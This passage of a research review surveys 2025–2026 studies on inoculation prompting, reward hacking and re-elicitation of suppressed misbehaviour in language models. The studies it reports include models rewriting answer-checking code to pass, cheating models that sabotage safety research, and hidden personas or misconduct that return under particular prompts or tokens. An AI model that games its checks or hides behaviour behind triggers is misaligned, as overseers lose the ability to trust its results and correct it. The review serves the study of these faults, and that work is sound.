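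A related method labels each training example with the kind of judge it is written for. Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, trained a model on politically slanted articles with labels such as "strong progressive", then asked for articles under the new label "unbiased". The model was even-handed in 64.8% of cases, compared with 49.4% for a model trained with shuffled labels and 49.8% for one trained without labels. The labels therefore helped only when they matched the articles. Before training on the slanted articles, the model scored 82.0% under the same instruction, so the labels prevented only part of the loss in even-handedness.

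### Permission to cheat in reinforcement learning

These experiments mostly used fixed examples. In reinforcement learning, a model can discover faulty behavior by itself, including *reward hacking*, which means earning reward through a loophole instead of doing the task. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied reward hacking in the kind of coding tasks used to train commercial models. Models that learned to cheat on the tests also sabotaged safety research and reasoned about harmful goals. According to Dubiński and colleagues, inoculation with a prompt that presented cheating as acceptable reduced this wider misconduct by 75–90%, although the models still cheated.

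*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reproduced the effect with Llama 3.3 70B on 103 coding problems with faulty tests. Models that cheated without the special prompt became more misaligned, while those that cheated with it scored about the same as models that never learned to cheat.

Jose and Stastny also tried to give the model the same information in advance, by training it on about 56,000 documents that described reward hacking as a useful way to find weaknesses. The model then spoke well of reward hacking, even when challenged. But after it learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than models that had not been trained on the documents. Misalignment scores ranged across runs from 0.37 to 0.55 with the documents and from 0.25 to 0.36 without them. Getting a model to endorse a statement therefore does not have the same effect as putting that statement in its training prompts. Jose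 and Stastny suspect that the documents strengthened an existing link between reward hacking and misconduct.

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) tested whether inoculation can stop the cheating itself. In their task, a model has to combine given numbers to reach a target, but it can also rewrite the program that checks its answer. They first fine-tuned models on a stronger model's solutions, about 1.2% of which involved cheating. After ordinary reinforcement learning, one 7-billion-parameter Qwen model cheated in more than 96% of cases.

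Inoculation means adding a description of the loophole to the training prompts. Two Qwen models trained this way cheated nearly 100% of the time when the description was present and almost never after it was removed. The models distinguished the two situations very clearly, but the test only removed the description and did not include prompts with similar wording.

With this method, the share of puzzles that the 7-billion-parameter model solved honestly fell early in training and only partly recovered, perhaps because a model that always cheats gets little practice at arithmetic. Removing the cheating examples before fine-tuning gave the best result of any method tested. Cheating stayed near zero, and the model solved about 78% of puzzles.

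Other results in reinforcement learning are less encouraging. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) compared remedies in a coding task and a medical conversation task. According to Africa and Holmes, inoculation gave only partial protection in that work. Jose and Stastny report that Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit in their replication of the Anthropic study.

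The kind of training may explain some of these differences. Mallen points out in *Alex Mallen's Shortform* that general permission worked in Anthropic's reinforcement learning, while fine-tuning on fixed examples needed requests that named the exact fault. Trainers can write such requests only if they know the fault in advance.

Stopping a fault also doesn't guarantee that the model will do the right thing instead. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* reports that inoculated models rarely both corrected a user's false claim and gave the right answer.

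### The effect of any fixed prompt

A model may also learn to show a behaviour only when the training prompt is present, whatever the prompt means. Riché and Warncke (2026) call this *conditionalization* in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*. They found that even an arbitrary prompt, if it stays the same throughout training, can keep learned traits from appearing when the prompt is absent. This is the second row of the table with g and c.

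Conditionalization suppresses wanted traits as well as unwanted ones, so it can make inoculation look more selective than it is. When Riché and Warncke rephrased the training prompt from example to example, wanted traits came back in some cases, but unwanted ones often did too. Across seven experimental setups, conditionalization explained part of the benefit of inoculation, but they could not determine how much, and the share seemed to depend strongly on the setup.

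The idea that models tie what they learn to the training prompt can't easily explain every result. Tan and colleagues' models still wrote insecure code after the "malicious, evil" prompt was removed, although they were much less misaligned elsewhere. If the models had tied everything they learned to the prompt, the insecure code should have disappeared too. The placebo result is even harder to explain this way, because the placebo prompt appeared as consistently as the effective one but gave no protection.

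### Opposite instructions with the same effect

The strongest evidence for a surface cue comes from changing the prompt after training. Tan and colleagues found that the prompt "You write secure code" could bring back broad misconduct in models inoculated against it. Dubiński and colleagues got the same result with harmless prompts such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". These prompts did not cause misconduct in the original model or in a model trained on secure code.

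One of their tests used 90 question-and-answer pairs that fit Adolf Hitler's biography, such as a preference for Wagner, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples. The 90 questions all included the same unusual formatting instruction. A model trained on this data in the ordinary way claimed to be Hitler 31% of the time when asked for its name in that format. The researchers then inoculated ten models by training them with the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". When tested without the prompt, seven of them made the claim at most 1% of the time.

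Restoring the prompt raised the rate to nearly 100%. "When roleplaying, be funny!" produced rates from 0% to 90%, depending on the model. "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also brought the persona back in many cases, so the models were evidently not following the instruction as a reader would. But a different training prompt, about well-known people of the twentieth century, suppressed the persona in every run, and only very similar prompts restored it. The size of the problem therefore depends on the wording the trainer chooses.

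GPT-4.1 trained on the control examples, in which the insecure code was for teaching, gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When the questions came with a similar note about a class, 7.1% of its answers were misaligned. GPT-4o hardly showed the effect.

The danger may be smaller in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its own outputs. Dubiński and colleagues approximated this by training GPT-4.1 on wrong trivia answers it had written. With the original training prompt, 11.6% of its answers to the standard questions were misaligned, compared with 21.6% when another model had written the training answers. Harmless and opposite prompts had no effect on the model trained on its own answers. Training on self-written answers did not have the same advantage for Qwen3-32B.

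### Meaning during training, resemblance afterwards

The placebo and the opposite prompts test different things, so their results don't conflict. The placebo replaces the prompt used during training, and its failure shows that the model's existing understanding of the prompt affects how much it learns. The opposite prompts are used after training, and they show which situations the model now treats as similar to the training examples. A model can use the meaning of "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to interpret its training data and still learn a boundary between situations that doesn't depend on the word "never".

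"Surface cue" doesn't quite describe that boundary either. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) tried many prompts on inoculated Qwen models and measured how much of the unwanted behaviour each brought back. They compared two predictors. The first was how similar the new prompt was in meaning to the training prompt, as measured by a separate language model. The second was how similar the inoculated model's internal activity under the new prompt was to its average activity on the training examples.

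| Behaviour | Model size | Correlation with text similarity | Correlation with internal similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad misconduct | 7B | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| Broad misconduct | 14B | 0.51 | 0.77 |
| Capital letters | 7B | −0.24 | 0.90 |
| Capital letters | 14B | −0.19 | 0.92 |

Measures of shared words were also weaker predictors than internal activity. The boundary therefore seems to follow the model's representation, which may not match the wording or a person's reading of the prompt. Kwon and colleagues chose the network layer with the highest correlation, which may exaggerate the result. They stress that a correlation doesn't show that internal similarity causes the behaviour.

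*Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* comes closer to a causal test. During reinforcement learning, it adds a penalty if the model's predictions of each word in the prompt drift from those of the original model, but leaves the model's responses free to change. In three tasks, this kept cheating below 3%, compared with up to 100% under ordinary training. How a model represents its task therefore seems to affect whether it learns to cheat, though these experiments did not test prompts that revive a suppressed fault.

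### Narrower boundaries

If every training example contains the request for the fault, the model never sees how to respond to a similar prompt without it. Dymkiewicz and colleagues' clean examples show good behaviour under other prompts. This helps narrow the range of prompts that produce the fault, but the request itself can still produce it. In Africa and Holmes's main tests, typing the request made 12–32% of answers misaligned.

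O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, taught a model a special token to isolate unsafe behaviour. After fine-tuning on risky advice, the model often still misbehaved when prompts negated the token or replaced it with English synonyms. The synonyms share no wording with the token, so the model had probably learned to associate misconduct with the token's general subject, whether the prompt affirmed or denied it.

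Africa and Holmes also use a new token, but they remove it before release, so users can't type it. They first train only the token's numerical representation, on about a thousand pairs of answers with and without the fault. They then use the token as the entire training prompt. In the tests where typing the English request had made 12–32% of answers misaligned, at most 8% now were. The fault returned when the researchers put the token back, so the method had only hidden the behaviour.

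The new token has to be far from ordinary text in the model's representation, and being impossible to type doesn't ensure that. Without the first stage, when the token started with the same representation as the word "thing", typing "thing" brought the fault back in two of the three models. When the token started with a random representation instead, typing the single letter "z" brought the fault back in Qwen.

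This matters for commercial models because Anthropic has used ordinary inoculation prompting to train Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview. The new token also has limits. One model lost part of the useful behaviour in its training data, and the method failed on harassment and on agreement with users' wrong answers. In the second case, the model still agreed with wrong answers without being prompted to, even though typed text did not bring it close to the internal state the token produces. Hiding the training prompt can't help if training has changed how the model behaves without that prompt.
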